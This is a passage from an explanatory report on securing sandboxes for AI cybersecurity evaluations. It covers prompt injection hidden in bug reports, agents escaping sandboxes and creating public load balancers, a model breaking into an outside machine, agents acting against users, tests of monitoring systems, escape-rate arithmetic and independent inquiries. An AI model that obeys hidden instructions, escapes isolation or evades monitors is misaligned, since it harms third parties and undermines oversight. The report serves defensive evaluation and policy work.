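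Both products had gone through the stricter development and review that companies apply to commercial software. The coding assistant's developers had argued that a user who asks the agent to examine a bug report consents to everything it does. The testers showed that someone could hide instructions in a report where the user would not see them. Reviewers can easily miss such a flaw if they share the designers' assumptions, which an actual attack also tests.

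Two products are too few to show how common these weaknesses are, and agent security may have improved since 2025. To check for this, Eykholt and colleagues reviewed OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, as it stood in February 2026. It had many more defences, but its main session still ran outside a sandbox by default.

Their method is also useful to evaluators. They attacked a separate copy of the coding assistant so that customers were not affected, and they had its source code and a diagram of its infrastructure. They believe a determined outsider could have learned much the same without the code and diagram, only more slowly. This supports Anthropic's advice to let the model study the configuration first, because hiding it mostly slows the test.

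### During runs and after changes

A sandbox can lose its isolation within hours if an administrator changes a rule or agents alter the network themselves, as they did when they created public load balancers at OpenAI. OpenAI is therefore adding automated probers that regularly test whether its controls work. It is also building tools that use its own models to look for flaws in software, supporting services and configuration. Its existing security teams are doing the first assessments, and the company wants to move towards continuous testing by autonomous agents.

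An open route can go unnoticed for no longer than the interval between probes, provided the probes test that route. With hourly probes, a route could stay open unnoticed for almost an hour, which is long enough for agents to steal credentials and pass them on.

Probes can also test the alarms. If a tester uses a decoy password, somebody should receive an alert, and the tester can measure how long that takes. METR's list of updates describes two outside tests of this kind, each lasting three weeks. In the first, published in March, a METR employee attacked part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. The second, published in October, was a similar test of OpenAI's monitoring, carried out with Redwood Research. Both found previously unknown vulnerabilities. OpenAI may be right that its current monitoring would have caught the July activity, but agents that try to avoid the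 monitoring could still succeed.

After any significant change, testers need to repeat the checks they did before the first run. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations a day after rebuilding its package proxy, and agents soon found a new way out. A supervised escape attempt with several agents, the same models and enough time might have found that route first.

A sandbox that passed its tests with an older model would need testing again with a newer one, even if the sandbox hasn't changed, because newer models escaped more often on SandboxEscapeBench.

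The table shows what each check could have found in 2026.

| Check | Failure it could have revealed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound attempts from every machine, with every credential in the exercise | Open connections in Irregular's environments | Routes that depend on unknown software flaws |
| Reference solution | Tasks with a missing file or target | Tasks that break after the check |
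| Configuration review | OpenAI's shared upload credential and excessive permissions | Unknown flaws in correctly configured software |
| Supervised escape attempt | Flaws in the package proxy, if the test included it | Routes that need more time or more agents |
| Automatic probes during runs | The load balancers created on 19 July | Routes the probes don't try |
| Repeated checks after a change | Routes through the rebuilt package proxy | Whatever the original checks would miss |

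### The arithmetic of many runs

Even a very reliable sandbox will probably fail at some point if enough agents use it. Let p be the chance that an agent escapes in one run, and N the number of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one escape is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

The table uses invented failure rates and the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search.

| Protection | Chance of escape per run | Chance of at least one escape |
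|---|---|---|
| One layer | 1 in 100,000 | 76% |
| Two independent layers, each failing once in 1,000 runs | 1 in 1,000,000 | 13% |
| The same two layers, with a shared weakness that defeats both once in 100,000 runs | About 11 in 1,000,000 | 79% |

The two layers in the second row are each much weaker than the single layer in the first, but together they are ten times as strong as that layer. The weakness they share more than cancels this advantage. A configuration review should therefore look for anything both layers depend on, such as an administrator's account or a package service.

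For the chance of any escape in 141,006 runs to be 1%, the chance per run would have to be about one in 14 million. Testers can't demonstrate such a low rate by trial. If n independent escape attempts all fail, testers can be 95% confident only that the chance of escape per attempt is below roughly 3/n. Showing that the rate is below even one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 failed attempts, more than twice the number of runs in the evaluation.

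A failed escape attempt by a model that is trying to get out is stronger evidence that the isolation holds than an ordinary run without an escape. If such a model were 1,000 times as likely to escape as one working on its task, 300 failed attempts would be as strong evidence as 300,000 ordinary runs. But the factor of 1,000 is a guess, and it could be much smaller when the comparison is with agents stuck on an impossible task. Escape attempts are a good way to find flaws, but failed attempts are weak evidence that none remain.

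Real runs are also not independent, because they often share a configuration and a mistake in it affects all of them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the environment is misconfigured, that each run then has a one in 1,000 chance of escaping, and that no run can escape otherwise. The average chance per run is still one in 100,000, but the chance of at least one escape falls from 76% to about 1%. If the environment is misconfigured, however, about 141 runs escape. Checking the configuration once before the runs start could prevent all of these escapes.

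Runs of the same task with the same model also tend to go wrong in the same way, and agents that communicate can build on each other's discoveries. So the formula illustrates how quickly small risks add up, but it can't predict how many escapes a real evaluation will have.

### Who checks the evaluator?

Anthropic's requirements apply in full whenever an outside organisation uses its own harness, sandbox or agents to run cybersecurity evaluations of Anthropic's less protected pre-release models. Evaluators must complete the pre-run checks, follow the rules on network access and scope, and monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout. If a run goes out of scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the run. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic has lifted its pause on outside cybersecurity evaluations.

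A commitment doesn't show that the evaluator has done the checks. Anthropic and Irregular could have had the same misunderstanding even with a signed promise, because both companies believed the environment was closed. A contract would be more useful if it required the evaluator to send the results of its outbound connection attempts before each evaluation and allowed the developer to repeat them. The contract should also name who stops a run and who notifies outsiders.

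The developer needs checking too, and outsiders depend largely on its cooperation to do this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, used non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including sandbox escapes. By then, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside party's machine, but Anthropic didn't find out until August. Reviewers who depend on a company's disclosures are unlikely to learn of incidents the company has missed.

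### METR's two inquiries

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood Research investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues had seven questions to answer, including some about the models involved, their instructions, their reasoning and whether they hid their actions. Six closely resembled questions METR had proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the attack. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI supplied the model access they used for their analysis.

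The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the question most relevant to isolation. It also excluded the extent of the security compromise, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike, among other advisers, to validate key findings, but it was working for OpenAI.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except the general scope and terms of their work. In return, the investigators could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the report didn't describe. They wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. One noted omission was how OpenAI had trained and used the internal model behind most of the attack. This arrangement lets a company protect its secrets while readers still learn that something is missing.

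The investigators couldn't run that internal model themselves. They analysed the transcripts mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack. They say they can't rule out that it misled them, though they saw no specific case of this. Another company's model would have been better for at least part of the work, if OpenAI's confidentiality rules had allowed it.

Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), citing The New York Times, wrote in a public letter to OpenAI that the company dictated the terms and allowed data from only one week. This is mostly right, since OpenAI set the period and almost all the data came from 7 July or later. But OpenAI also provided a transcript from June on request, and it extended the visit from two days to six when the investigators needed more data. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), on a Senate probe of the company, also calls the inquiry incomplete and limited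 in scope.

METR's second inquiry, into Anthropic's four incidents, has broader terms.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two days on site, later extended to six | Eight weeks, with an option to extend |
| Transcripts | About 1,300, almost all from 7 to 13 July | Includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents |
| Models | No access to the main model | Access to the relevant models under discussion in July |
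| Staff | Longer conversations with nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |

Anthropic announced the signed agreement on 9 September and said it intended to give METR as much time as needed. METR's list of updates up to 5 November contains no report on these incidents, but it also omits the August report on OpenAI, so the absence doesn't prove that no report exists. METR published a study of Anthropic's research speed on 5 November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this is separate from the hacking inquiry.

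METR also has to protect what companies show it. It increased its security spending after the theft and probing of its systems earlier in the year, which it called near-misses. It holds a SOC 2 Type I certification, which means an outside auditor examined the design of its controls at one point in time. A Type II audit would also test whether the controls work over several months.

### From voluntary checks to official ones

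In testimony to the US Senate on 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that he also said agents often work too fast and do too much for people to supervise in detail, so companies rely on AI to monitor AI. He asked companies and the government to publish more about incidents and about how well safeguards work. The hearing ended without agreement on next steps.

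Disclosure is still largely up to the companies. Representative Casar's office published a letter complaining that OpenAI had not released the logs he requested and had pointed him to existing accounts, including the METR and Redwood report. OpenAI had excluded some questions from that report, so it can't replace the logs on those questions. Two writers quoted by Common Dreams want a federal body that could demand documents and testimony. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates aircraft accidents. Such powers would have let investigators examine OpenAI's safeguards without its consent. The investigators would still need technical experts, and accident investigations usually begin after the harm has happened.

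Official audits could come earlier. A bipartisan House bill would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security audits, according to a news report reproduced by Representative Lieu's office. The US Department of Commerce would accredit the auditors. California's legislature has passed SB-813, a bill on independent verification organisations, according to CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*.

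Official guidance since July has been voluntary. Three US agencies published guidance in October that helps define an incident. Evaluators also need a procedure for testing their sandboxes, and Anthropic's requirements are more useful for that, but they bind only organisations that test Anthropic's models. A common standard would let an evaluator such as Irregular, which works for several developers, prepare one set of evidence for all of them. Audits would also have to cover the evaluators' own networks, because an auditor who inspected only Anthropic's systems would not have found the open connections at Irregular.
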